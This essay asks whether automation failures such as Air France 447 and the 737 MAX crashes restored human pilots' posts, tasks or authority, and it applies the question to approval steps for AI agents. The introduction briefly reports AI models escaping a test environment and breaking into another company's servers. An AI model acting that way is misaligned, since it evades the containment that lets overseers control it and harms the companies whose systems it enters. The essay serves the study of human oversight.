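# Whether automation accidents brought human operators back or only paused their removal

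## What would count as bringing people back?

The US Federal Aviation Administration's design standard *Automation* (2003) defines automation as a device or system doing by itself something that a human used to do. Airlines, stock exchanges, railways and welfare offices have automated more and more of their work over the past half century, and occasionally one of these systems fails badly enough to make news worldwide. Examples include the loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009, the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, the US stock market's "flash crash" of 2010 and the software error that nearly bankrupted the trading firm Knight Capital in 2012. After such a failure, many people expect humans to take charge again.

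Much of the current argument about artificial intelligence rests on the same expectation. In February 2026 Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, recalled the head of a leading AI company telling him privately that "the best case would be a Chernobyl-scale disaster", because governments would then regulate (NDTV, *"Chernobyl-Scale Disaster" Warning In AI Guru Stuart Russell's Note To World*). *AI race 'raises risk of tech Hindenburg disaster'* (Sample, 2026) reported a warning that month from Michael Wooldridge, a professor of AI at Oxford, that a disaster like the Hindenburg airship fire of 1937 could shatter confidence in the technology. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had got out of a test environment and broken into the servers of another AI company, Hugging Face. *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (Ortutay, Huamani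 and O'Brien, 2026) quoted an executive who expected the episode to push OpenAI and its competitors towards more rigorous testing and containment. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026), Andy Burnham called on nations to rally behind the principle that humans must always retain control over AI systems.

Regulation, lost confidence and better testing can all follow a disaster without anyone regaining a job or a decision. A government can respond to a crash by ordering a software patch, for example. A testable version of the expectation that accidents bring people back is roughly that, after a bad enough failure, people regain something they had lost to automation and keep it.

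### Post, task and authority

"Control" covers at least three things, and an operator can quite easily lose one while keeping the others. The post is being present, whether in the cab, on the trading desk or at the screen. The task is doing the hands-on work. Authority is having the final decision when the person and the machine disagree. Operator removal means taking any of these away from a person.

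A warehouse worker who walks wherever the software sends him has kept his post and his task but lost most of his authority. A supervisor who watches forty delivery robots from another city does none of the driving, and nobody rides along with them, but a working stop button gives her a good deal of authority. The attendant on a train that drives itself has a post but may have no task or authority. These differences matter because a company that announces "a human in the loop" after an embarrassing failure may have hired somebody to sit at a screen with no power to refuse anything.

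Engineers grade this by levels of automation. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, working on remotely operated undersea vehicles, drew up a ten-level scale. At the bottom the computer gives no help, and at the top it decides and acts without regard to the human. The middle levels differ slightly in how much authority the person keeps. At level five the computer acts only if the person approves, while at level six it acts unless the person vetoes the action within a limited time. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, kept the levels and added types. They split a job into gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do and doing it, and each stage can have its own level. Software may gather and rank all the data and still leave the choice entirely to a person. They also stressed that automation changes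 what people do rather than merely replacing it. A person who comes back after ten years therefore comes back to a different job.

Later work distinguishes more sharply between doing a task and having authority over it. One engineering study, *The Effects of Levels of Invocation Authority on Adaptive Automation*, examines systems that shift work between person and computer as they run, and treats the authority to order a shift as a separate variable. Who holds that authority affects performance, workload and awareness of the situation, independently of which function the computer takes over. For software teams that include AI, *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) defines autonomy as the authority to carry out a task, break it into parts, start it, and change the terms on which people and machines work together.

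*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the scale now used for AI agents back to Sheridan and Verplank's, through the levels that carmakers use for self-driving. (An AI agent is an AI model that uses software tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little or no step-by-step instruction.) In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) name five levels after the user's remaining role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. An approver signs off on consequential actions and helps when the agent is stuck. An observer can only read the logs and pull an emergency switch. They mainly argue that the level is a design decision, separate from how capable the agent is. If they are right, as seems very likely, a company can give a person a more active role in an afternoon and take it away just as quickly, so the date of any observation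 matters a great deal.

### Four outcomes, and a refund desk

In a *reversal*, the strongest outcome, people regain a post, task or authority that automation had taken, and still hold it years later. In a *pause*, people return or further automation stops for a time, and then the move to automation resumes. In a *partial return*, people get back some monitoring, training or authority while the automation keeps doing the task. An *automatic safeguard* is a machine check or limit that engineers add to an automated system after a failure, such as a cap on a program's daily spending, without bringing anyone back.

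One failure can produce several of these at once, in different parts of the same job. Suppose an online shop has an AI agent that reads complaints and issues about 1,000 refunds a week on its own. One weekend it pays hundreds of customers twice. For the next three months, the shop puts every refund through an approval step, a point at which the system must wait for a person's consent before acting. After that, only refunds above $100 need approval.

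| | Post: is anyone there? | Task: who acts? | Authority: who has the last word? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the error | Nobody | The agent | The agent |
| The next three months | A clerk, full time | The agent, once the clerk consents | The clerk, on every refund |
| Since then | A clerk, a few hours a week | The agent | The clerk above $100, the agent below |

Suppose 960 of the weekly refunds are small, averaging $25, and 40 are large, averaging $300. The shop has had a pause for the small refunds and, provided the rule survives, a partial return for the large ones, where the clerk has some authority again but the agent still does the work. It has not had a reversal, which would require clerks to rule on every refund, large or small, and still be doing so years later. If the shop's programmers also made it impossible to refund the same order twice, they added an automatic safeguard, which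 quite possibly does more than the clerk to prevent a repeat.

How much authority came back depends on what one counts and when one looks. The clerk now decides 4% of refunds, which account for a third of the money ($12,000 of $36,000 a week). Most reporters visit in the second month and will write that humans are back in charge. By the fifth month this is mostly false, and by the third year the shop may have raised the limit to $500 without telling anyone.

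The clerk's consent may also have meant little. A thousand approvals in a 40-hour week leaves her under two and a half minutes for each, even if she does nothing else. Feng and colleagues list "meaningless rubber stamping", where a bored user agrees to everything, among the open problems for the approver's role. Human oversight means a person's ability to watch, understand, stop and correct an automated system, and a consent button provides only part of that. In Feng and colleagues' scheme, the "user" of an agent may itself be an AI. A shop that gave the clerk's approvals to a second AI model could therefore keep its approval step and its place on the ladder with no person involved, although that step would be an automatic safeguard by the definitions above.

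### Misreading the record

Real cases are harder to judge than the invented shop, where all the facts are known, partly because only some of them get public attention. Air France 447 and Knight Capital are famous because they were spectacular, and fame brings investigators, hearings and lawsuits that ordinary failures don't attract. This probably makes a visible return of people more likely in famous cases than in obscure ones. Publicity also skews the record in the other direction, because a firm that quietly scraps a bad system and rehires its staff makes no headlines. It is not obvious which effect is larger. Choosing cases by how they ended is a worse problem. The Washington Metro, where drivers took over from automatic control after a fatal collision in 2009, shows that people can come back but doesn't help estimate how often they do.

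Reports of AI agent failures are filtered even more heavily. As Fischer and Presta (2026) point out in *AI Goes Off Script*, companies now decide how, when and what to report after an incident. The companies involved have therefore strongly influenced which agent failures are known.

To know what an accident changed, we also need to know what would have happened without it, and nobody observed that. Russell's unnamed executive cited Chernobyl, and nuclear power illustrates the difficulty well, though it isn't a case of operator removal. Reactors are few and large and have dated permits, so researchers can count them, yet they still disagree about the effects of accidents.

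US utilities were already cancelling nuclear reactors before the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in March 1979, which is often said to have ended the building of nuclear plants in the United States. Koomey and Hultman (2011), in *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause*, checked that explanation against the dates on which US reactors got their permits, went into service or were abandoned. About 40% of all the reactors that utilities cancelled were cancelled before 1979. The last order came in 1978, and utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973. Economic conditions also discouraged construction. Electricity demand grew by about 7% a year until the early 1970s, but by only about 3% by the end of the decade. Utilities usually aim for 15–20% more capacity than peak demand, and by 1975 they had 35%. Interest rates peaked at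 around 20% between 1979 and 1981, which made reactors more expensive to finance. France, Germany and Britain also had rising costs and late plants, with no comparable accident. Koomey and Hultman accept that the new safety rules after Three Mile Island raised costs and delayed some plants already under construction. Hultman and Koomey (2013), in *Three Mile Island*, warned against overstating the effect of Fukushima in the same way, since nuclear power worldwide faced economic obstacles before that accident too.

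Poberejsky and Gex (2024), in *The effect of TMI on the electric grid*, argue instead that the accident turned the public against nuclear energy, halted the growth of the US reactor fleet and stifled innovation. The timing of orders supports Koomey and Hultman, because orders dried up in 1978, before the 1979 accident. "Halted" is also a strong word, since utilities were still adding reactors in the mid-1980s. We cannot tell from the dates whether orders would have revived later without the accident, and Koomey and Hultman concede that we will probably never know exactly how to divide the blame.

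The opposite mistake is to conclude that an accident had no effect because the trend continued. If software's share of a job rises from 40% to 60% in the ten years after a failure, but would otherwise have reached 80%, the failure prevented half of the increase. Chernobyl seems to have had a somewhat similar effect. Qian (2023), in *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment*, found that the disaster reduced worldwide growth in the number of nuclear plants, and that the reduction came from longer construction delays in democracies. The delays also kept older, less safe plants running longer, so the slowdown did not necessarily make nuclear power safer. Such studies are rare. *Measuring the Impacts of Nuclear Accidents on Energy Policy* (2016) found only a handful of econometric papers on how accidents affect nuclear policy and capacity.

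Dated rules help a great deal in distinguishing a reversal from a pause, or a slowdown caused by the accident from a coincidental one. The date of the first draft matters as much as the date of adoption, because if a regulator had already proposed a rule before the accident, the accident may have sped it up but did not inspire it. Expiry dates and later amendments can show that a rule was only a pause. Staffing counts show whether the post came back, as long as they cover years before and after the failure and count people on duty, not people on the payroll. Judging whether people took back the task requires data on the machine's share of the work over time, such as refunds that no person touched, minutes of flight on autopilot, or orders that a program sent by itself.

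Authority is the hardest to document. A rule can give the clerk the final say, but only a log of her refusals shows whether she uses it and whether her refusals stand. A low refusal rate could mean that she has stopped reading or that the agent has stopped making mistakes. Planting a few deliberately wrong refunds among the real ones would help distinguish the two.

Each of these series also needs a comparison, ideally with a similar operator that had no accident. Suppose a rival shop, with the same agent and no double payments, introduced its own $100 approval step in the same month because the bank that handles payments for both shops had asked for one. Then the error explains the three months in which the clerk approved everything, but probably not the rule that lasted.

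## What did Air France 447 change in the cockpit?

Air France flight 447 had three qualified pilots aboard, so nobody could respond to its loss by putting people back in the cockpit. By 2009, however, the autopilot did most of the flying on long flights while the pilots supervised, with authority to switch it off. On 1 June 2009, over the Atlantic on the way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, the autopilot disconnected by itself. The pilots suddenly had to fly the aircraft themselves, and four minutes and 23 seconds later it hit the sea, killing all 228 people on board.

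### From cruise to impact

The fullest account is the *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, France's air accident investigation authority. The BEA had to wait 23 months for the flight recorders, which lay about 3,900 metres underwater. At around 2 a.m. (UTC) the captain went to rest, leaving two co-pilots in charge of the Airbus A330 at 35,000 feet. The one flying was 32 and had 2,936 hours of experience, and the one monitoring was 37 and had more than twice as many.

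An airliner works out its airspeed from Pitot probes, small forward-facing tubes that sense the pressure of the oncoming air. At ten past two, ice crystals probably blocked them. The speed on the left-hand display dropped from about 275 knots to 60. The computers detected that the measured speeds no longer agreed, and the autopilot disconnected, followed by the automatic engine control.

At that moment the flight computers also switched from "normal law" to "alternate law". These control laws are the rules the computers use to turn the pilot's stick movements into movements of the control surfaces. The switch removed the protection that prevents a pilot from stalling the aircraft. A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle (the angle of attack) and loses much of its lift, and the pilot recovers by lowering the nose.

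The flying pilot raised the nose to 11 degrees within about ten seconds, while making large, rapid side-to-side stick movements. His colleague called out that they had lost the speeds, read out fault messages in no clear order and told him several times to descend. He lowered the nose somewhat, but the aircraft kept climbing and slowing down. The stall warning, which had already sounded briefly twice, began to sound continuously 46 seconds after the autopilot disconnected. He applied take-off power and pulled the nose up again. The aircraft peaked at about 38,000 feet and started to fall.

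The other co-pilot then took the controls, and the first took them back almost at once without saying so. The captain returned a few seconds later, about a minute and a half after the disconnection. By then the aircraft was dropping at roughly 10,000 feet a minute with its nose still up and its engines near full power. None of the three ever identified the stall. All the airspeed displays were correct again within about a minute of the original fault, but the aircraft was already outside the limits of normal flight.

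### Lost practice, missing training or misleading instruments

The crash became the standard example of automation leaving pilots out of practice because so little was wrong with the aircraft. The engines worked, the control surfaces followed the pilots' inputs, and the initial fault was brief. Following the procedure for unreliable airspeed, which is to hold the nose angle and engine power at suitable fixed settings, would very probably have prevented the crash.

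The flying pilot's logbook fits this reading well. In the previous six months he had flown 368 hours, with 18 take-offs and 16 landings. A reasonable guess is that he flew by hand for five minutes during each one. That would total less than three hours, nearly all of it at low altitude, where an aircraft handles differently than it does in the thin air at 35,000 feet.

The BEA found a gap in the co-pilots' training more than a loss of practice. Both had done a simulator exercise on unreliable airspeed during the previous training season, but neither had trained for it at high altitude or practiced flying by hand there. Training had apparently been better at Air Inter, a French airline that merged into Air France in 1997. The captain learned to fly the smaller A320 there that year, and his course included unreliable airspeed in a session that also covered flight at 35,000 feet. The Air France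 A320 courses that the co-pilots took in 1998 and 2004 had no unreliable-airspeed exercise.

A rival reading puts most of the blame on the sensors, displays and alarms, and the BEA supplied plenty of evidence for it:

- Several computers had identified the cause of the trouble, but no message on the fault screen clearly told the crew that the airspeeds disagreed. The messages listed the consequences instead.
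- The flight director, a pair of bars on the main display that show a pilot where to steer, vanished and came back several times. During the stall warning its bars called for the opposite of what the pilots needed to do.
- The cockpit had no display of the angle of attack.
- The stall warning depended on valid angle-of-attack readings, and the computers discarded those whenever the measured speed fell below 60 knots. So the warning stopped when the stall was at its worst. When the flying pilot finally pushed the nose down, the speeds became valid and the warning started again.

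The last item is the most damning, because the aircraft set off an alarm just as he began to do the right thing. The problem with the probes was also already known. Airbus and Air France were replacing that model, and the first aircraft in the fleet had received its new probes on 30 May, two days before the accident. The European Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) had reviewed earlier icing events and confirmed that the failure was serious, but decided not to make the replacement compulsory.

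The BEA accepted both kinds of explanation and did not rank them, but the order of events suggests a rough division. The flying pilot made his first nose-up inputs within seconds, before the alarms had much time to mislead anyone, so surprise and poor preparation probably explain the start better. The instruments seem to better explain why three pilots failed to work out what was happening in the next three minutes. According to the BEA, other crews had also repeatedly failed to apply the unreliable-airspeed procedure, and their aircraft survived. The flight 447 pilots therefore seem more unusual for their stick inputs than for missing the procedure.

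The explanations call for different remedies. If pilots have lost practice, they should fly by hand more on ordinary flights, which would return some of the task to them. If they lacked training, simulator sessions may be enough. If the instruments misled them, engineers should fix the instruments, and pilots need not take back any of the task.

### What was compulsory and what was advice

The hardware changed fastest. Air France had replaced every pitot probe of the old model by 11 June 2009, ten days after the crash. An EASA directive then banned that model from A330s and A340s, and allowed each aircraft only one probe of the newer model from the same manufacturer. These repairs kept the autopilot working in conditions where it might otherwise have disconnected, but returned no control to pilots.

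A less well-known EASA directive of December 2010 did give pilots a small part of the task. After an airspeed failure, they must leave the autopilot off until the speeds have been plausible for 30 seconds, because an autopilot working from bad data could pitch the aircraft sharply up or down. This is a clear case of a binding rule that puts a person in charge because the machine can't be relied on, though it applies only for a few minutes in a rare emergency.

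Most of the other changes concerned training. In summer 2009 Air France gave its Airbus pilots an extra simulator session that included high-altitude flight in alternate law, the approach to a stall, and landing without airspeed readings. In September Airbus recommended similar training to all operators. In July 2011 the BEA asked EASA to make regular exercises in hand-flying, stall approach and stall recovery mandatory, including at high altitude. A year later it asked for training that would surprise pilots, because crews knew the existing exercises too well. Recipients of the BEA's 41 recommendations had to say what they were doing about each one but did not have to comply.

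It also recommended that EASA and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) consider requiring an angle-of-attack display, which would have helped pilots monitor the aircraft whether they or the autopilot were flying. Seven years later, such a display was still optional on the Boeing 737 MAX. Airbus has meanwhile built some aircraft that detect unreliable airspeed automatically and show the pilots a substitute speed, computed largely from the angle of attack. This automatic safeguard would probably have helped the crew of flight 447 more than any encouragement to fly by hand.

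In the United States, the main binding change is a November 2013 training rule that gave airlines until 2019 to comply. According to *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016), an audit by the US transport department's Office of Inspector General, the rule requires pilots to train in recovering from stalls and "upsets" (a dangerous pitch, bank or speed that can lead to loss of control), in slow flight, in flying without reliable airspeed readings, and in flying departures and arrivals by hand. The European Union made upset training compulsory in the same decade.

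Flight 447 explains at most part of the American rule. The FAA first proposed rewriting its training requirements in January 2009, before the accident. Congress then ordered stall and upset training in 2010, mainly in response to Colgan Air flight 3407, which had stalled and crashed near Buffalo, New York, in February 2009. The exercise in losing reliable airspeed seems more likely to have come from flight 447.

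American guidance on flying by hand outside the simulator is advisory. The FAA's *Manual Flight Operations* (2013), a one-page safety alert, encouraged airlines to give pilots opportunities to hand-fly after an analysis of flight data found an increase in handling errors. It did not mention flight 447. The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022) is much longer and goes further, recommending that airlines encourage pilots to hand-fly whole departures and arrivals from time to time, and potentially entire flights, when the captain judges it sensible. It advises against quotas, such as ten hours a month, unless scientific evidence supports them, and states that it does not have the force of law.

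| Date | Change | Compulsory? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| From June 2009 | New airspeed probes | Largely, by EASA directive | A repair; pilots regained nothing |
| Summer 2009 | Extra simulator session at Air France | Airline's own decision | Partial return (training) |
| September 2009 | Airbus recommends a similar session | No | Partial return where airlines agreed |
| December 2010 | Autopilot stays off until speeds are plausible for 30 seconds | Yes, by EASA directive | Partial return (the task, for minutes) |
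| July 2011 | BEA proposal on angle-of-attack displays | No | Would be a partial return (monitoring) |
| January 2013 | FAA alert on hand-flying | No | Partial return where airlines agreed |
| November 2013, compliance by 2019 | US stall, upset and hand-flying training | Yes | Partial return (training) |
| November 2022 | FAA circular on hand-flying | No | Partial return where airlines agreed |
| On some later Airbus aircraft | Automatic backup airspeed | Manufacturer's decision | Automatic safeguard |

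None of the changes listed comes close to reversing the shift to automation. The compulsory ones improve what pilots can do if the autopilot fails, but leave the autopilot flying the rest of the time.

The advice also leaves out high-altitude flying. The 2013 alert suggested practising manual flying outside the airspace where aircraft fly with reduced vertical separation. That airspace begins at 29,000 feet, and airlines require the autopilot there because aircraft may pass only 1,000 feet above one another. Flight 447 got into trouble at 35,000 feet. An airline that followed the suggestion exactly would give its pilots more practice at low altitude, but they would still depend on the simulator to practise for the conditions that Flight 447's crew could not handle.

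### Do pilots now fly by hand more?

Nobody seems to know for certain whether pilots have flown by hand more since Air France 447. Aircraft record when the autopilot is on, so airlines could measure how much their pilots use it, but only two of the nine randomly chosen US airlines that the DOT Office of Inspector General visited had done so. FAA officials estimated that pilots used automation 90% of the time, but said that no industry-wide analysis backed the figure. Three years after its alert, the FAA had not checked whether hand-flying had increased.

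The auditors' findings suggest that little, if anything, had changed. Two of the nine airlines discouraged hand-flying in normal conditions. One of these told pilots to use the highest level of automation and to hand-fly only in "low-threat" environments. This resembled the FAA's advice, but senior managers admitted that their pilots rarely, if ever, flew in such environments. A pilot who tested others on the FAA's behalf said that most "turn on the autopilot as soon as they can", because a mistake while hand-flying could lower their marks. None of the airlines' initial simulator programmes specified how much time pilots had to spend on manual flying.

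Changes in the airspace, however, were increasing pilots' reliance on automation. By 2016 the FAA had introduced more than 1,550 precise satellite-guided procedures that rely on automated systems, and seven of the ten busiest US airports had sharply increased their use of such arrivals between 2010 and 2013. The auditors expected pilots to have even fewer opportunities to fly by hand. They recommended standards for judging whether pilots got enough practice. The FAA agreed and pointed to its 2013 training rule, but the auditors left the recommendation open because the agency had not explained how it knew the rule's exercises would be enough.

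Later evidence is more limited but supports the same conclusion. In its 2022 circular, the FAA wrote that pilots fly by hand for only a small portion of flight time, usually just take-off and landing. AirlineRatings' *Cockpit automation leading to airline industry complacency* cites a 2019 survey by the International Air Transport Association, the airlines' trade body, in which only 36% of respondents said their airline supported manual flying without restrictions. The other 64% presumably includes respondents whose airlines have reasonable restrictions, so the figure is weaker evidence than it sounds.

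Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025) reported on a survey of training managers and chief pilots at just over twenty airlines. About 30% said they had limited knowledge of how well their pilots could fly by hand. All the European airlines said their pilots practised this both in simulators and on ordinary flights. If true, that would be the best sign yet of a partial return to manual flying. But the evidence comes from a few managers describing their own airlines, and Sunjoo Advani, who presented the results, doubted some of the European answers.

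Respondents also said that pilots avoid hand-flying because they fear being flagged by the software that airlines use to search flight data for deviations from the normal path. Less experienced pilots practise hand-flying least. Regulators probably did not intend this effect. Airlines use the software to make flying safer, but it discourages the practice that the FAA recommends, even when an airline officially encourages it.

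Pilots' own complaints have changed little. AIN's *Pilots Speak Out on Automation in EASA Survey* (2013) reported that 80% of 151 respondents thought basic flying skills declined for lack of practice, and 72% thought it difficult to regain control when the automation reached its limits and disconnected. In FLYING's *Union Urges ‘Back-to-Basics’ Approach to Pilot Skills*, the largest US pilots' union makes a similar complaint and urges regular hand-flying. Unions have an interest in showing that pilots are indispensable. But if airlines had returned a substantial share of the flying to their crews since 2009, regulators, auditors and trainers would probably have noticed, and those who have looked at the question all describe crews doing too little of it.

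This evidence can't establish how much pilots would fly by hand if flight 447 had landed safely. Without the accident and the advice that followed, more airlines might have banned hand-flying altogether. But the autopilot already did so much of the flying that there was little hand-flying left to preserve.

### The convictions of 2026

On 21 May 2026, almost seventeen years after the crash, the Paris court of appeal (Cour d'appel de Paris, 2026) convicted Airbus and Air France of involuntary manslaughter and fined each €225,000, the maximum. Together the fines come to less than €2,000 for each person killed. The judgment overturned an acquittal of April 2023. The judges in that earlier trial had found some imprudence by the companies but no indisputable causal link to the accident, according to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026).

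The main dispute was again over causation. Airbus's defence argued that the pilots' mistakes alone had caused the crash, so any fault by the company had not caused the deaths. In its summary of the faults, the Cour d'appel de Paris rejected this outright as inconsistent with the evidence. It held that Air France's training for such situations was absent or unsuitable, and that this negligence contributed to the deaths indirectly but with certainty. Arab News' *French court finds Air France, Airbus guilty of involuntary manslaughter* quoted the court as holding the two companies "solely and entirely responsible".

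That is a stronger statement than anything the BEA wrote. Its investigators listed the pilots' inappropriate inputs among the events that led to the crash, but their job does not include assigning blame. The two positions are compatible, because a pilot can make the decisive error while someone else is responsible for leaving him unprepared. The French pilots' union SNPL, in *Crash du vol AF447* (2026), welcomed the judgment as an essential step in recognising who was responsible.

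The conviction isn't final. Airbus announced the same day, in *AF447 Flight* (2026), that it would appeal to the Court of Cassation, which reviews questions of law and does not retry the facts. It pointed out that investigating judges had dismissed the case in 2019 and that the ruling contradicted both the prosecutors' submissions and the 2023 acquittal. The appeal appears to be still pending as of early December 2026. Several sets of French judges have thus disagreed, on largely the same facts, about whether the companies' faults caused the deaths.

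If the judgment stands, it will be harder for a company to rely on pilots as the last safeguard, fail to prepare them for the automation disconnecting, and then blame pilot error. The judgment will not require airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often. A manufacturer or an airline can reduce its legal risk by training pilots better for sudden handovers. It can also try to make handovers rarer, which would leave pilots with even less to do.

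## What did the 737 MAX crashes give back to pilots?

The crew of flight 447 had to take over when the autopilot quit, but the pilots of the two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft that crashed in October 2018 and March 2019 were already flying by hand. Software repeatedly pushed the nose down as they tried to raise it. The crashes killed 346 people, and aviation authorities grounded the model worldwide.

Each 737 MAX that crashed had a full crew responsible for flying it, and no one had cut a crew position. But the pilots lacked two parts of human oversight, because Boeing had not told them that the flight-control software existed and they found it very hard to stop.

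### Why Boeing added MCAS

Boeing used software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to make the 737 MAX's control column feel heavier at a high angle of attack, such as near a stall or in a hard turn. In its review of the aircraft, the FAA (2020) traced the need for MCAS to the engines, which are larger than those of the previous 737 generation and sit higher and further forward. At a high angle of attack, they make the column feel lighter than US regulations allow. The rule applies even though airliners rarely fly like that, and Boeing also wanted the MAX to handle like its predecessor.

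Pulling the control column moves the elevators, hinged panels at the back of the tailplane. The tailplane itself (the horizontal stabiliser) also tilts. Pilots normally tilt it with switches on the control wheel so that they don't have to keep pulling or pushing the column. This is called trimming. MCAS tilted the tailplane automatically, pushing the aircraft's nose down.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, described the original version of MCAS in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). MCAS came on when a pilot was flying by hand with the wing flaps retracted and the angle of attack passed a threshold. The aircraft has two sensors for this angle, one on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one. The pilots could stop or reverse the stabiliser's movement with their trim switches. If the reading was still high five seconds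 after they let go, MCAS started again. Each command moved the stabiliser a set amount from its current position, so several in a row could add up to more than the elevators could counter.

After the second crash, the FAA convened the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of experts from its own staff, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities. According to the panel's report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), Boeing first designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed, then extended it to low speeds and made it much more aggressive. The panel believed that if the FAA's technical staff had fully understood MCAS, they would probably have demanded a separate analysis, which would probably have shown that the stabiliser could overpower the elevators.

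MCAS was removed from the draft crew manual during certification, so pilots weren't told about it and the FAA board that sets training requirements didn't fully understand it. Boeing had meant the alert for disagreement between the two angle-of-attack sensors to be standard, but it worked only if the airline had chosen an optional angle-of-attack gauge.

### Three flights with the same fault

The first crew to face a false MCAS activation in the Lion Air aircraft landed safely. The aircraft's left angle-of-attack sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right one because a repairer had miscalibrated it. At liftoff, the captain's stick shaker began vibrating the control column to warn of an approaching stall, and it continued for the whole flight. The captain's and first officer's instruments showed different speeds and altitudes. After the flaps were retracted, MCAS pushed the nose down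 for ten seconds, and did so again each time the crew corrected it.

After the aircraft had trimmed itself several times, the pilots noticed, and the captain used two cutout switches to disconnect the stabiliser's electric motor. When he switched the motor back on, the trouble returned, so he switched it off again and the crew trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight to their destination. After landing, the captain told an engineer about the speed and altitude alerts and a warning light.

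The next crew flew the same aircraft out of Jakarta as Lion Air flight 610 on 29 October 2018. They countered the first nose-down movements and then extended the flaps for almost two minutes, which kept MCAS off. After they retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered it each time, but their last few corrections were too small, and the aircraft hit the Java Sea with 189 people on board.

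Nine days later the FAA issued an emergency directive requiring crews who encountered these symptoms to follow the existing procedure for a runaway stabiliser and leave the cutout switches off for the rest of the flight. The agency also told Boeing to fix the software. The aircraft kept flying in the meantime, with the pilots as the safeguard.

On 10 March 2019, shortly after Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 left Addis Ababa, the aircraft's left angle-of-attack sensor jumped to 74.5 degrees, about 59 degrees above the right one. MCAS pushed the nose down for nine seconds, and the captain only partly reversed it. He fully reversed a second push, but the aircraft was still out of trim. The pilots discussed the cutout switches, and the flight data suggest they used them, as the directive required.

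The cutout switches also disconnected the pilots' own electric trim. That left only a hand wheel to move the stabiliser, and JATR pointed out that the wheel gets harder to turn as the aircraft flies faster or gets further out of trim. The crew had to keep pulling on the column to stay level. About 32 seconds before impact, the recorder logged two brief electric trim inputs, so somebody had probably switched the motor back on. MCAS acted again five seconds later, and all 157 people on board died in the crash.

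On paper, the pilots had full authority over MCAS throughout. But the surest way to stop it was to cut power to the stabilizer trim motor, which also disabled the electric trim switches, their easiest means of undoing what MCAS had already done.

### The four-second pilot

Boeing had considered that MCAS might activate wrongly, and rated the hazard in normal flight as "major", below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". It did so partly because it expected pilots to readily recognise the stabiliser's movement, pull against it, promptly retrim and, if the movement continued, follow the runaway-stabiliser procedure from memory.

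FAA guidance for test flights often allowed a pilot one second to recognise a fault and three more to react, and JATR found that manufacturers seemed to treat these times as a design assumption. MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second, so in four seconds it would move the stabiliser about 1.1 degrees, which a pilot should easily overcome. At the same rate, the ten-second push on the Lion Air flights would have moved it about 2.7 degrees.

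The panel found no studies that supported the four seconds. The three-second part dated back decades, to when crews constantly watched their autopilots. A NASA study had found that working airline pilots took substantially longer, even when they expected the event. Unlike an airline pilot on a routine flight, who expects no fault, a test pilot knows which fault is coming and what to do about it. Oddly, the rules required a manufacturer to justify its recognition time only if it assumed less than one second, so it could assume one second without showing that this was enough.

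The NTSB mainly criticised Boeing's tests. The simulator trials moved the stabiliser as MCAS would, but did not simulate the sensor failure that could cause this movement. The test pilots therefore felt the column grow heavy and saw the trim wheel turn, but without the stick shaker or the alerts about speed and altitude. The three crews who faced the failure in flight had all of these at once, and none responded as Boeing had assumed. The NTSB compared their situation to that of the flight 447 crew, who also had a stream of messages and no clear diagnosis.

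In Boeing's defence, it used the same assumptions about how pilots would respond for all its models, and they were consistent with FAA requirements and guidance. That makes the error more worrying, because other aircraft may depend on the same assumptions. The NTSB therefore asked the FAA to have every manufacturer of US-certified airliners recheck such assumptions against all the alerts a failure could set off. It also asked for better methods for testing how pilots respond, and for cockpit systems that show a crew what to do first. JATR recommended designing aircraft to eliminate hazards, so that safety depends less on pilots' actions.

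Neither of these remedies returns any flying to pilots, who were already doing it. The reviewers mostly wanted aircraft that place fewer demands on pilots in an emergency and give them more information.

### MCAS before and after the grounding

The FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March 2019 and lifted the order on 18 November 2020. By its own count it spent more than 60,000 hours on the review. These are the main changes to MCAS and to what pilots know about it:

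| | Before the grounding | Since November 2020 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors | MCAS acts on one | The computers compare both; a lasting difference of 5.5 degrees or more turns MCAS off for the rest of the flight | Automatic safeguard |
| Repetition | It can start again five seconds after each pilot correction | One activation per event; the angle must return to a low value before another | Automatic safeguard |
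| Strength | Repeated commands can add up to more than the elevators can counter | It stops while the control column alone can still control the nose | Automatic safeguard that returns authority |
| Sensor alert | Works only with an optional gauge | Works on every MAX | Partial return (monitoring) |
| Information and training | MCAS left out of the crew manual | MCAS training, including a full-motion simulator; eight new or revised emergency procedures | Partial return (training) |

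The limit on MCAS's strength matters most for pilots' authority. Aviation Today's *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Approved* (2020) quoted the FAA's directive, which requires that pilots have enough control without using either the electric or the manual trim. A pilot who doesn't know what is happening can now hold the nose up just by pulling back on the control column.

Another addition makes the flight-control computers check each other and stop faulty stabiliser commands. The FAA had found a very unlikely computer failure, unrelated to the sensors, that a pilot would have had to counter in time. It required that, after any foreseeable failure of the stabiliser system, safe flight not depend on how quickly the crew carries out a procedure. For this system, the agency thus stopped relying on the assumption that a pilot would respond within four seconds.

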